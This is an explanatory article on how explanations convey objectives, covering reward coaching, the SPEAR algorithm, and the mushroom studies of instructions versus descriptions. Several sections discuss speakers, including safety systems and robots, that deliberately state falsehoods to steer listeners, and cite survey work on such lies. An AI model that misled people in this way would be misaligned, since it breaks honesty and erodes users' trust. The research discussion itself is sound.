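# How much an explanation can convey about an objective

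## What it takes to pass on an objective in words

People and AI systems often have to pursue objectives that someone else knows better than they do, and the most common way to pass on an objective is to explain it. Researchers study which parts of the objective an explanation conveys, what coarse or missing words leave out, and whether the listener then behaves differently. Their work draws on reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn to act for numerical rewards), the cognitive science of language, and AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend).

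A small example shows most of the difficulties. A visitor is in an office building when the fire alarm goes off. She knows a short way out through the centre hallway and a longer one by the west stairs, but she doesn't know where the fire is. The building's safety system has the fire's location and announces that the centre hallway is on fire. Tabrez, Leonard and Hayes (2025), in *Single-shot policy explanation to improve task performance via semantic reward coaching*, use a similar scene to test an algorithm that chooses such sentences.

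The visitor's situation is where she stands and what is happening around her, and her actions are the steps she can take. An objective is what an agent is meant to bring about. Formal models write it as a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation or action, with higher numbers being better. Tabrez and colleagues set +100 for reaching an exit, −100 for fire and −1 for every step. Suppose the hallway route takes 10 steps and crosses one burning spot, while the stairs take 25 steps. Without the announcement, she expects 90 points from the hallway and 75 from the stairs, so she takes the hallway and gets −10. Her regret is the reward she loses by acting on what others have told her instead of on the true objective. Here they have told her nothing, and her regret is 85 points. Her policy is the rule that determines what she does in each situation, including in corridors she never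 enters today. The horizon is the number of decisions she will make on her own after hearing the announcement. It is one if a single junction lies ahead, and long if she will work in the building for years.

The announcement is not quite true, because only part of the hallway is burning. In an example from Tabrez and colleagues, the listener ends up believing in fires that do not exist but still takes the best route. If our visitor now imagines five burning spots, she values the hallway at −410 instead of the correct −10. The stairs are better at either value, so her regret is zero.

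A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If we divide the building into 20 stretches of corridor, each as likely to burn as not, a complete map of the fire takes 20 bits, because about a million maps are possible. The choice between hallway and stairs takes at most one bit. Bits also measure how much a message helps a particular listener. A message that doubles the probability she gives to the right answer is worth one bit to her. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026), which studies teams of large language models that have to pool their clues, describes a case where a true reply raises the probability of the correct option from 1/4 to 1/2 for two teammates. The reply counts as two bits, one for each teammate. Repeating the clue is worth nothing, because it no longer changes anyone's probability.

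### The five links

An explanation passes on an objective only if the speaker knows the objective, the language can express it, and the listener understands it, adopts it, and acts on it in situations that nobody mentioned. Information lost at an early step is not recovered later. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) formalizes this for a designer who communicates preferences to an AI system. The system's version of the reward function depends on the true one only through the message, so a message of *k* bits gives the system at most *k* bits of information about the true function, however capable the system is.

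An explanation can fail because the speaker has the facts wrong. If a sensor reports the fire in the wrong hallway, the system may relay the report faithfully and the visitor may understand every word, yet still walk into the fire. The speaker may also be unsure of the objective itself, for example if the system's programmers never decided whether to send people through light smoke to avoid a crush on the stairs.

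The system may lack the words it needs. If it has phrases only for the north and south halves of the building, and the fire and the safe stairs are both in the north half, it cannot warn her away from the fire without also warning her away from the stairs. The algorithm of Tabrez and colleagues requires every place it has to warn about to fall under at least one available phrase. If any place does not, the problem has no exact solution.

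Exact wording can make a sentence harder for a listener to understand. Tabrez and colleagues point out that a visitor told of a fire near Conference Room 3 may not know what to do, but can replan on hearing the less accurate statement that the north half of the building is burning. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of methods that guide AI agents through language, similarly attributes many failures to words that do not correspond to anything the agent can do or check. More detailed wording does not necessarily help.

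A person can understand an objective without adopting it. An employee hears the announcement, believes it and goes back for his laptop, because getting out quickly is not what he cares about most. The visitor already knew that fire is bad and lacked only its location. In the formal model, telling someone where the fire is and persuading them that fire is bad look alike, since each changes the number attached to a place. Something similar happens in language models. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the model gpt-oss-20b find its way through a maze drawn in text. In three of its collisions with walls, the model chose a direction that it correctly said was blocked when asked. The researchers asked the question in a separate run and picked these three cases as illustrations, so the cases show that the gap can occur but not how often. *LLMs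 are Greedy Agents* (2025) reports a related test of an older model, Gemma2 27B. In 89% of cases, the model correctly worked out which option a standard decision formula favoured. The paper calls the failure to act on such knowledge the "knowing-doing gap".

The last kind of failure occurs when the listener applies the words too broadly or too narrowly. Suppose the system tells the visitor to take the west stairs, meaning today, and she concludes that the west stairs are the safe ones. A month later she takes them and walks into smoke. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) simulated this mistake in *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*. Their speaker chose its words to guide only the current choice. The listener was pragmatic, meaning that it inferred what the speaker wanted from its choice of words as well as their literal meaning, and it assumed that the speaker had many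 future choices in mind. It overgeneralised, and did worse in later situations than a listener that took the words literally.

### Instructions, descriptions and demonstrations

"Take the west stairs" is an instruction because it names the action to take. "The centre hallway is on fire" is a description. It conveys how good or bad a feature or situation is and leaves the visitor to plan her own route. In the formal model in *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022), an instruction supplies part of a policy and a description supplies part of the reward function. If the visitor is on a floor from which she can't reach the west stairs, the instruction is useless to her, but the description still rules out the hallway.

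A colleague who walks to the west stairs and lets the visitor follow gives a demonstration, which shows the desired behaviour instead of stating it. She gets out, but she cannot tell whether he took those stairs to avoid a fire or because he had parked his car on that side.

An explanation is any set of words that gives information about an objective, or about the reasons for an action, beyond naming the action. A description of the objective is an explanation, and so is "take the west stairs, because the centre hallway is on fire". "Take the west stairs" alone only names the action, so it is not an explanation.

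Ordinary speakers often combine directions with information about the goal. In *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty*, Zhou, Besch and colleagues (2026) asked 50 people who could see a whole map to write messages for a partner who had to find a treasure while seeing only their immediate surroundings. (They use "explanation" broadly, to cover all such messages, including plain directions.) By a keyword count of the 1,200 messages, about three quarters gave step-by-step directions, about three quarters indicated where the goal was, and 58% did both. Message length was strongly correlated with the share of corridors and dead ends on the map (rank correlation 0.73) but almost unrelated to the distance to the treasure. People seem to have written more when a wrong turn would set their partner back further.

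None of these definitions depends on who is speaking. Sumers and colleagues have a person talking to an artificial agent, and Tabrez and colleagues have a machine talking to a person. Tabrez and colleagues also had one robot correct another that was clearing a table. The first robot told the second that an energy drink in the trash meant a bad reward, although the two represented the table differently internally. The same models cover all these cases because they require only a speaker who knows a reward function, some shared words and a listener who plans.

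The models achieve that economy by taking much of understanding and adoption for granted. Tabrez and colleagues assume that the listener understands the phrases, plans competently and is wrong only about rewards. Sumers and colleagues assume that both sides already agree on what the words mean. A frightened visitor and a language model may each violate these assumptions in different ways, and only experiments can show how badly.

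### Beliefs, choices and policies

An explanation can change what the visitor believes about the hallway, which way she turns at this junction, or her policy, which is what she would do at any junction. These are separate effects, and a change in policy is much larger than the other two. In the earlier example of the imagined fires, a good choice rested on a partly false belief, and in the maze example a correct belief had no effect on the choice.

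Tabrez and colleagues measured both of the first two effects. They gave 38 people five tasks, including route-finding, a fire rescue and clearing a table. Half the participants received a step-by-step plan, and half received a description of where the bad rewards lay. After the advice, those with the plan chose correctly in an average of 4.74 tasks out of five and those with the description in 4.31, a difference that could be chance in a group of this size. Their knowledge of the task differed much more. It was accurate in 1.82 tasks for people with the plan and 4.11 for people with the description. A plan can evidently correct a person's choice without changing their beliefs about the task. Tabrez and colleagues call the first measure "policy accuracy", but participants only picked from a list of options in the scene they had just received advice about. They were not tested again with the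 scene changed, so it remains open whether either group had acquired a better policy.

A claim that explanations *reliably* change behaviour can mean at least three different things, each with its own test.

- Across listeners: play the same announcement to a hundred visitors and count how many avoid the hallway. An average will not do. Zhou and colleagues found that people who had a message took about eight fewer steps to the treasure than people without one, and an average gain of that size is compatible with some readers doing worse.
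- Across new situations: keep the visitor, and change the floor, the building or the place of the fire. The longer the horizon, the more this sense matters.
- Over time: put the same visitor in the same situation a month or a year later.

Health research gives some idea of how hard the test over time is. Yang, Li and Liu (2025), in *Inconsistency between words and deeds*, pooled 92 studies of exercise with 47,548 participants and found a correlation of 0.41 between intention and behaviour, which means intention accounted for about 17% of the variation in behaviour. *Feeling connected but dissimilar to one's future self reduces the intention-behavior gap* cites meta-analyses in which roughly half of the people who intended to take up a healthy behaviour failed to follow through. These people had already formed the intention, whereas an explanation must first lead its listener to form one.

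### Many reward functions, one policy

The visitor got out without learning where the fire was, for a reason that applies to reward functions in general. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that anyone who wants a reward function only to compute the best policy can use any reward function that has the same best policies as the true one. There are always many of these. For example, doubling every reward in the building, so that an exit is worth 200, a fire −200 and a step −2, leaves the best route unchanged.

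A less obvious example is potential shaping, which gives every place in the building an arbitrary number, called its potential, with zero for the exits. The reward for each step is then changed by adding the potential of the place she enters and subtracting that of the place she leaves. (The full definition also discounts later rewards.) Along any route to an exit, these changes cancel except for the potential of the starting point, which is subtracted from the total. If that potential is 30, the hallway falls from −10 to −40 and the stairs from 75 to 45, so the stairs are still 85 points better. A listener who learned the shaped numbers would therefore still behave perfectly, despite being wrong about the reward for nearly every step.

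How much error is harmless depends on how the listener chooses actions. If she always takes a best action, any change to the rewards that leaves the best actions the same is harmless. If she chooses noisily, taking better actions more often but not always, fewer changes are harmless. Doubling all the rewards, for example, makes her favor better actions more strongly, which changes her policy. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that two reward functions give such a listener the same policy only if they differ by potential shaping and by changes that leave the expected reward of each action the same.

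How much an explanation must convey also depends on the surroundings. A visitor who thinks smoke is deadly and one who thinks flames are deadly will leave by the same stairs if smoke and flames fill the same hallways. If the smoke has drifted away from the fire, they will take different routes. The colleague's demonstration told her so little for the same reason: no number of demonstrations can distinguish between two reward functions that produce the same behaviour. A sentence that is enough to guide today's choice may therefore be far from enough over a long horizon.

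Marklund and colleagues argue that the shortfall could be disastrous for very capable AI systems. Under the conditions of their model, a sufficiently capable agent that pursues a fixed objective over outcomes in a complex environment causes a catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large number of bits about the true reward function. In the same model, an agent that behaves simply or at random does not cause a catastrophe.

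## Changing behaviour by correcting beliefs about rewards

The announcement about the centre hallway changes the visitor's route by changing what she believes about rewards. Tabrez and colleagues call this policy elicitation: a speaker gets another agent to adopt a target policy by correcting its beliefs about rewards. In their formal definition, the listener starts with a reward function R₀, which holds her beliefs about how good each situation s is. The explanation amounts to a correction U, a number for each situation, which she adds to what she already believed:

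R₁(s) = R₀(s) + U(s)

She then replans, which means that she adopts the policy with the highest expected total reward according to R₁. The explanation succeeds if this new policy, π₁, earns enough by the true reward function R:

expected R under π₁ ≥ τ

An expert in the task sets the threshold τ. In the building example, the announcement leads the visitor to subtract 100 points from each spot she now believes is burning, so she switches to the stairs. If τ is 50, the stairs pass with 75 points and a 45-step detour would pass with 55, but the hallway fails with −10. The visitor plans with R₁ while the speaker judges the result with R, so the definition does not require the correction to be true.

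Tabrez and colleagues also give a second condition, which compares the true value of the best policy with the value of the listener's policy according to her own beliefs. Taken literally, it would pass people who are confidently wrong, a flaw that the threshold on true reward does not have. Before the announcement, the visitor expects 90 points from the hallway, which is only 15 away from the 75 points that the best route earns, but she would actually get −10.

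### From describing robots to coaching people

Policy elicitation grew out of software that describes a robot's policy in words. In *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, Hayes and Shah (2017) wrote algorithms that describe what a robot does and answer a co-worker's questions about it, so that someone who cannot read the control code can find a fault. Their method describes a set of situations by searching for the shortest logical combination of ready-made phrases that picks out that set.

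In 2019, Tabrez, Agrawal and Hayes used explanations to correct a person's mistakes, in *Explanation-based Reward Coaching to Improve Human Performance via Reinforcement Learning*. Their program divides the true reward function into components, such as one for each rule of a game. For each combination of components, it simulates a player who knows only those, then checks which simulated player behaves most like the person. If the best match lacks some components, the program adds them back one at a time to find which would raise the player's reward the most. The robot then tells the person about that component, in a sentence of the form "if you do this, you will fail the task because of that".

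The method scales poorly, since ten components require 1,024 simulated players and twenty require over a million. It also handles only rewards that the person has missed, so it doesn't cover someone who avoids a harmless corridor because she imagines a danger there.

Twenty-six people from a university tested the program by playing a colour version of Sudoku with a robot arm. They filled a six-by-six board with coloured blocks, without repeating a colour in a row or putting two blocks of the same colour next to each other. The robot had access to every solution, and it interrupted when a player was about to place a block that would make the game impossible to finish. Some players heard only that the move would lead to failure, and others also heard which rule it would eventually break. Eight of ten games failed when players heard only the warning, compared with two of ten when they also heard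 the reason. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about 2% of the time (by Fisher's exact test). The researchers had expected both kinds of warning to prevent the bad moves.

Players who ignored warnings that came without reasons wrote afterwards that they had not trusted the robot. One complained that it "was not giving me the reasons why the move was wrong". Of the two who failed despite hearing reasons, one was too absorbed in the game to take in what the robot said, and the other had come to see it as a competitor.

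The result is good evidence for adding reasons to warnings, but weaker evidence that wrong beliefs about rewards cause people's mistakes. Before the game, the researchers had taught everyone the rules and tested their understanding with small puzzles, so the players already knew the reward function in outline. Their mistakes probably came from failing to see several moves ahead, and a warning that named the rule gave them something to check on the board.

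### How SPEAR chooses its words

SPEAR (Single-shot Policy Elicitation for Augmenting Rewards), a later algorithm by Tabrez, Leonard and Hayes, can correct beliefs about whole regions of a building at once. It starts with an estimate of the listener's reward function. In the simulated evacuations, the program observes a person exploring a 40-by-40-square building 25 times before any fire breaks out and infers which exits she knows.

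The program then computes the route such a person would take and simulates it in a model of the real building, adding up the true rewards. When the total falls past a failure threshold, it records the square responsible. It can repeat the simulation to allow for missteps, as Tabrez and colleagues did ten times in tests where the simulated person took the intended step only 85% of the time. The result is a list of the squares she needs to hear about, which leaves out fires in rooms she would never enter.

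The next task is to put the list into words. Each available phrase covers some squares and has a cost, which may simply be its length. Phrases can also combine, as in "in the north half and near the lifts", so ten basic phrases give up to 1,023 combinations. SPEAR chooses among them with an integer program, an optimisation problem whose variables are whole numbers. Here the variable xⱼ is 1 if the speaker uses phrase j and 0 if not:

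minimise Σⱼ cⱼxⱼ + L Σₖ Σⱼ vₖⱼxⱼ

subject to Σⱼ uᵢⱼxⱼ ≥ 1 for every dangerous square i on the list

The first sum adds up the costs cⱼ of the chosen phrases. In the second, vₖⱼ is 1 if phrase j covers square k of the route the listener should take, so this sum adds a large penalty L each time a chosen phrase warns her off a square she needs. The constraint requires at least one chosen phrase to cover each dangerous square, where uᵢⱼ is 1 if phrase j covers dangerous square i.

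The program has three possible outcomes. If the total is below L, the phrases cover the danger and leave the desired route alone, and the speaker can use them. If no set of phrases covers every dangerous square, there is no solution. If the total is above L, the phrases cover the danger but also part of the desired route. (L has to be larger than any realistic cost of words, or a long and accurate sentence would look like a harmful one.)

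Suppose that three squares in the building are burning and L is 100. The result then depends on which phrases the listener knows.

| Phrases the listener knows | Cheapest way to cover the fires | Squares of the safe path covered | Total | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "centre hallway" and three room names | "centre hallway", cost 1 | 0 | 1 | Use the phrase |
| Three room names | All three names, cost 6 | 0 | 6 | Use the phrases |
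| "north half" | "north half", cost 1 | 1 | 101 | Plan another route |
| Two of the three room names | None | – | – | No solution |

When the total is 101, SPEAR marks the wrongly covered square as bad in its own copy of the true rewards and computes a new best route, which avoids that square. It then starts again, and repeats this until it reaches one of the other two outcomes. Suppose the new route leads to a south exit in 40 steps and stays out of the north half. Telling the visitor "The north half is on fire" now gives a total of 1 and sends her the right way. She earns 60 points instead of 75 because of the missing phrase, but she stays safe.

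Tabrez and colleagues ran SPEAR on randomly generated buildings with randomly placed fires and phrases, and the simulated people earned substantially more reward after the advice. When a vocabulary of nearly 10,000 phrases allowed a low-cost solution, SPEAR found one within 50 seconds. The earlier method of Hayes and Shah takes one or two minutes with ten phrases, and it fails when no exact description exists. In one large building, adding phrases sometimes cut SPEAR's computing time sharply because it no longer had to search for other routes. These simulations test only the computation, because the simulated listener understands every phrase and replans without error.

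### Why a false statement can lead to the right action

When SPEAR lacks an exact phrase, it overstates the danger by design. This often does no harm. Suppose the visitor's only mistake is to believe in fires that do not exist, and none of these is on the best route. She then values the best route correctly and every other route at or below its true worth. No other route was better to begin with, so she still picks the best one.

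The argument fails if she is also unaware of a real fire on some third route, because she may then overrate that route. It can also fail if she might stumble, because imaginary fires beside the safe path make that path look risky.

The same reasoning explains why SPEAR usually points out bad places instead of good ones. A warning can cover any part of the building the visitor does not need to cross, but a recommendation has to fit the safe route much more closely, because it also attracts her to everywhere else it covers.

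Overstatement also makes the announcement more likely to work when the visitor doubts it. If she believes with probability p that the hallway contains one fire, she values the hallway at 90 − 100p points and prefers the stairs, at 75, once p exceeds 15%. If the announcement makes her think of five fires, she values the hallway at 90 − 500p and prefers the stairs once p exceeds 3%.

Truth and usefulness are separate properties of a statement. *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?* (2024) gives an example in which a speaker tells a listener how many points an object's features are worth. If spots are worth 1 point, "spots are +2" is false, but it can help the listener choose a spotted object when that object is best. "Red is 0" may be true without helping the listener choose.

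Such exaggeration can improve an immediate choice but harm later ones. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2021), in *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions*, simulated a game of this kind with coloured shapes. The listener chose one of three objects after receiving a single message about the value of a colour or a shape. One simulated speaker sent whichever message made the listener most likely to choose the best object. Only 33% of its messages were true. The listener picked the best object 77% of the time with this speaker, compared with 50% with a speaker that sent only true messages.

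Across all possible sets of three objects, however, the listener earned less on average after messages tailored to the current choice (0.486 points) than after the truthful speaker's messages (0.539). The comparison somewhat overstates the immediate benefit of falsehood, because the truthful speaker picked true facts at random, including facts irrelevant to the available objects. Speakers became more truthful when they considered more of the listener's possible choices. A sentence like "the north half is on fire" is therefore easier to justify during a single evacuation than in a new employee's safety training.

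Earlier work on explanation ruled such sentences out. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017) treats explaining as removing differences between two parties' models of a task, and allows only statements that agree with the explainer's own model. It warns that without this restriction, a machine could deceive people. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) counts it as a lie when an agent communicates information it knows to be false. By that definition, a safety system lies if it knows exactly where the fire is and announces that the whole north half is burning, even if the announcement is helpful.

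People disagree about whether it is acceptable to give someone a false explanation. Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018), in *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, asked 147 people to judge scenes from a search of a building after an earthquake. In one scene, a rescuer wonders why a teammate is taking a roundabout route. The true answer involves several piles of rubble, but the false statement that one door is blocked would satisfy him. Respondents leaned towards approving of the lie until they learned that the rescuer would probably find out. After that, only those who had imagined the misled rescuer as a robot still leaned towards approval.

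Participants were much more comfortable with a true but coarse explanation that the left and right parts of the building are not connected in the upper part of the map. Only 15% of those who imagined a human teammate objected to it, although the speaker had not used this fact in planning the route. The lie in this study only spared the speaker some talking, so people might judge a lie that saves a life more kindly. But a lie that is discovered can also make later announcements less effective. A visitor who learns that most of the north half was never on fire may give the next announcement less than the 3% or 15% credence needed for it to work.

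### Two studies of the explanations

Tabrez and colleagues first asked 12 graduate researchers in AI and robotics to rank three wordings of the same correction on six qualities, including usefulness and ease of understanding. The participants did this for two route-finding tasks, two fire rescues and a task in which a robot clears a table. In the table-clearing task, the numerical version used object codes and coordinates. The exact version described bad rewards when the red cereal and the purple cereal are placed in the trash can, and the relaxed version replaced the two names with "cereals".

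Nine of the 12 participants said they would choose the relaxed wording for further tasks. Their preference between exact phrases and numbers depended on the task. In the fire rescues, they preferred exact phrases on most qualities. In the route-finding tasks, they tended to rank numbers higher, clearly so on all six qualities in one task but only on conciseness in the other. A few coordinates are probably easy to find on a small grid, whereas an exact phrase takes longer to read and adds no information.

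The participants ranked the explanations after seeing the best behaviour, so they were judging in hindsight which explanation would have helped. None of them had to act on an explanation.

The second study, run online, is the comparison described earlier. People who read relaxed reward explanations knew far more about the tasks than people who read step-by-step plans, but made slightly fewer correct choices. The gap in knowledge is partly due to the study's design, because the reward explanations stated where the bad rewards were, while readers of the plans had to work that out.

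With 19 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only large effects. Tabrez and colleagues took the lack of a significant difference in choice scores (p = 0.157) as support for their prediction that the groups would perform equally well, but it is weak evidence for that. Plans may have a modest advantage for the choice at hand. The results do not show that reward explanations lead to better choices than plans, although the paper's summary suggests that reward explanations improve people's decisions.

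Reward explanations earned more trust than plans, averaging 5.83 against 4.66 on a seven-point scale. They may also have required more effort (3.56 against 2.73), but that difference could be due to chance. One participant who was given a plan reported following the directions closely and said they "ignored what I first selected". The Sudoku players had done the opposite when the robot gave no reasons. The two groups probably differed because the Sudoku players could see the whole board and thought their moves were fine, while the online participants knew that the task description hid some details.

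The immediate multiple-choice test also favoured plans, because people could read the answer almost directly from a plan. The difference in knowledge might have affected people's choices in a changed scene.

### When the assumptions fail

One of SPEAR's four assumptions about the listener and her surroundings is that she understands the phrases. A visitor who hears that the north half of a building is on fire may not know which way north is. If she guesses wrong, she subtracts 100 points from the safe half and walks into the burning half. The integer program would not detect this problem, because "north half" is short and so carries a low penalty. Such mistakes were less likely in the studies, because the researchers referred to things participants could see in a picture, such as "the purple and orange cells". Tabrez and colleagues acknowledge that in real use, designers may have to write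 suitable phrases by hand for every new setting.

SPEAR also assumes that the listener can plan. A frightened visitor may believe that the hallway is on fire and still be unable to work out which of the other corridors leads outside. Telling her to take the west stairs would help her more. Similarly, the Sudoku players probably knew the rules but could not follow the consequences of a move far enough, so teaching them more about the rules would not have solved their problem. Reasons could still help by persuading them to listen. The formal model cannot capture this effect because its listener always adds the whole correction to her beliefs.

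This approach also assumes that the person's mistake is about rewards. Suppose the visitor heads for a locked side door because she thinks it will open. She is right about what is good and bad but wrong about what her actions will do. A program that can only correct beliefs about rewards might conclude that she doesn't know how bad the corridor to that door is, and tell her it is dangerous. She would turn around and get out, but on another day, when the door was unlocked, she would avoid a usable exit. Tabrez and colleagues mention in their 2019 paper a rival approach that infers what a person wrongly believes about the effects of her actions. A shared control system then compensates for the error without telling her.

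Some evidence indicates that people think in terms of rewards. For *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026), researchers collected 363 explanations from people who were learning a robot's policy. The most common kind referred to features of the environment, their costs and the trade-offs between them. This suggests that people can use corrections about rewards. It is weaker evidence about why people make mistakes, since a person can reason sensibly about costs and still be wrong about something in the environment, such as a door.

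The remaining assumption is that the environment keeps working in the same way while the listener acts on the explanation. If the fire doors lock two minutes after the alarm, the visitor could hear about the hallway, correctly choose the west stairs and find the door locked. Her beliefs about the fire would still be accurate, but the policy she based on them would no longer work. A second announcement could redirect her, provided the program's model of the building includes the doors and their timer.

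## Instructions and descriptions

Someone who can speak only once has to choose words that will help with decisions nobody can foresee. Sumers and colleagues studied this problem in *How to talk so AI will learn*, using a game about picking mushrooms.

A mushroom's colour and pattern determine its value. Green adds 2 points, red adds nothing and blue takes away 2. Spots add 1 point, a solid cap adds nothing and stripes take away 1. There are nine kinds, from spotted green (3 points) to striped blue (−3). In symbols, the reward for mushroom a is

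R(a, w) = w · φ(a)

where w lists the six weights and φ(a) has a 1 for each feature the mushroom has and a 0 for each it lacks. The product adds up the weights of the features that are present.

The speaker is a guide who knows w. The listener is a tourist who doesn't know w and has to pick one mushroom from a patch s containing three kinds. The guide makes a single statement u, which is either an instruction that names a kind of mushroom to take or a description that gives one feature a value from −2 to +2. Both can see today's patch, but Sumers and colleagues assume that neither knows which patches the tourist will visit afterwards.

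For today's choice, a statement is worth the reward that the tourist can expect after hearing it:

present(u, s) = Σₐ π(a | u, s) R(a, w)

Here π(a | u, s) is the probability that he picks mushroom a from patch s after hearing u, and the sum runs over the three mushrooms in the patch. For later choices, the guide averages the same quantity over every patch he might meet:

future(u) = Σₛ P(s) present(u, s)

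There are 84 possible patches, and each has the same probability P(s) of 1/84. The horizon H is the number of picks the tourist will make, including today's. The guide's utility is the average over all of them:

U(u) = (1/H) present(u, s) + (1 − 1/H) future(u)

At H = 1, only today's patch counts. At H = 4, it has a quarter of the weight and the unknown patches have the rest.

### Why the best sentence depends on the horizon

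The simplest tourist is a literal listener. Given an instruction, he takes the mushroom it names if he can see one, and otherwise picks at random. Given a description, he believes the stated value and assumes the other features are worth 0. He then chooses with some noise, picking each mushroom with probability proportional to exp(3 × its expected reward). He is about 400 times as likely to pick a mushroom he believes is worth 2 points as one he believes is worth 0.

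Suppose today's patch holds a spotted red mushroom (1 point), a solid red one (0) and a solid blue one (−2). If the listener is told "Take the spotted red one", he earns 1 point, the most this patch offers. If he is told only "Green is worth +2", the description is true but doesn't help him choose, because nothing in the patch is green. He then picks at random and averages −0.33 points.

In later patches the order reverses, and the description is worth more than the instruction. Spotted red mushrooms grow in 28 of the 84 patches, where following the instruction earns him 1 point. In the other 56 he picks at random from the remaining kinds and averages −0.125, so the instruction is worth an average of 0.25 points per patch. Green mushrooms grow in 64 patches, where he almost always takes a green one and averages 2 points. In the other 20 he guesses and averages −1, so the description is worth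 an average of 1.28 points per patch.

The same arithmetic gives the values of two other true statements, and of all four at longer horizons.

| Statement | Today (H = 1) | Average future patch | H = 2 | H = 3 | H = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the spotted red one" | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| "Spotted is +1" | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| "Blue is −2" | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
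| "Green is +2" | −0.33 | 1.28 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.87 |

The instruction is the best choice at H = 1, and the fact about green is best at H = 4. In between, the best choice is "blue is −2", which steers him away from the worst mushroom today and stays useful later. The simulated speaker of Sumers and colleagues follows the same sequence in a patch where spotted red is best. It first steers the listener to that mushroom, then describes blue, and finally describes green.

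A better instruction would make little difference. Even "take the spotted green one", which names the best mushroom, averages only 0.75 over future patches, because most patches don't contain one.

Instructions become more useful as patches grow. With five mushrooms, an instruction can always identify the best one, but a single feature often can't. With three, descriptions work almost as well as instructions. In the 2021 simulations by Sumers and colleagues, an ideal describer, whose descriptions were true only about half the time, earned the listener 1.67 points per patch, compared with the 1.75 that perfect instructions would earn.

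### What the choice of words gives away

Someone who hears that some of the exits are open will usually conclude that others are closed, since the speaker could have said "all". The Rational Speech Acts framework, a theory from cognitive science, treats such conclusions as reasoning about why the speaker chose these words over others. A pragmatic listener applies it to the guide. He assumes that she picks statements with higher utility more often, with probability

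P(u | w, s, H) ∝ exp(β U(u))

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and a larger β means a more careful speaker. He then works backwards with Bayes' rule from the statement to the weights that would have made her choose it:

P(w | u, s, H) ∝ P(u | w, s, H) P(w)

P(w) is how plausible he found those weights beforehand.

From "take the spotted red one", he can infer that spots are probably worth more than a solid cap, because the patch also held a solid red mushroom. If tomorrow's patch has a spotted green mushroom and a solid green one, he will lean towards the spotted one. The literal tourist has learned only about spotted red mushrooms and will pick at random.

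How far he should take this depends on the horizon the guide had in mind, and he may not know it. Sumers and colleagues let the listener infer it together with the weights, by adding up over the possible horizons:

P(w | u, s) ∝ Σ_H P(u | w, s, H) P(H) P(w)

The kind of statement the guide makes is evidence about the horizon. With the weights and patch above and β = 3, a guide who can choose only between the instruction about spotted red and the description of green gives the instruction 98% of the time at H = 1, but only 21% of the time at H = 4. A listener who thought both horizons equally likely would put the probability of H = 1 at 82% after hearing the instruction, and the probability of H = 4 at 98% after hearing the description. He doesn't know the weights, so he has to repeat the calculation for every set of weights he considers possible.

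The listener therefore learns something about today's mushrooms from an instruction, but also has reason not to read too much into it. A description suggests that the guide chose a fact of general importance. After hearing that green is +2, the simulated listener concludes that no pattern is likely to be worth as much as +2 or as little as −2, since the guide would have had reason to mention one that was.

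### Treating a reward function as evidence

The same reasoning works when the speaker is an engineer and the message is a numerical reward function. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) starts from the fact that engineers write reward functions with particular situations in mind. Its example is a robot that should reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. The designer chooses weights that work well on a test map of dirt and grass, and never thinks of lava. A robot that treats those weights as a complete statement of what the designer wants may drive straight through lava.

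The robot should instead ask which true weights w* would have led the designer to write the weights w̃ that it received, given the training map M. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that

P(w̃ | w*, M) ∝ exp(β E[w* · φ(ξ)])

where ξ is the path that a robot following w̃ would take on the training map, φ(ξ) counts the features along it, and E is the average over such paths. The designer is likely to write weights that produce good behaviour on the map she has in front of her. This has the same form as the guide's utility at H = 1, with the training map in place of today's patch.

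Suppose the robot starts out thinking that lava might be worth −10, 0 or +10. On a map without lava, all three values lead to the same behaviour, so the designer's weights for that map don't show which value is right, even if she wrote a 0 for lava. The robot should remain unsure. If it plans with the average of the three values, lava counts as 0 and the robot drives across it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot plan for the worst value it still considers possible, so it goes around the lava.

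In their simulations, lava covered 5% of the new maps, and robots that reasoned this way entered it less often than robots that took the reward function literally. This held even when the robots had no lava sensor, only 50 raw measurements of the ground, which followed a different pattern over lava. Both kinds of robot did worse when a program first sorted each piece of ground into dirt, grass or target, because the program had no label for lava and sometimes classified it as a target.

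The exact version takes a lot of computation because it has to consider every reward function the designer could have written. One shortcut is to work out how a robot would behave on the training map under the designer's weights, then treat that behaviour as a set of demonstrations. This works because, on this view, the written rewards only convey which behaviour is good on that map.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. They suggest that the robot use its uncertainty to ask the designer questions. Another remedy is to give it more evidence. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets the designer write a separate reward function for each of several environments and combines them, assuming that each is independent evidence about the same true weights. If one of those environments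 contains lava, the designer has a reason to account for it in the reward function. The method then plans with the average of the weights that remain plausible, so it offers less protection than caution does against anything absent from those environments.

### What people chose to say

Sumers and colleagues tested whether people talk as the mushroom model predicts. They recruited 119 people online and kept the 99 who passed their checks. Each played the guide for 28 tourists, which yielded 2,772 statements. Every tourist visited one patch that the guide could see, and then zero, one or three unknown ones. The guides chose their statements from menus and never learned how the tourists fared.

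Most guides favoured instructions when the tourist had a single patch to visit and descriptions when there were more. More than 90 of the 99 guides used both. The change between one patch and two was much clearer than the change between two and four, so they may mostly have distinguished "only today" from "other days too", without weighing the exact number.

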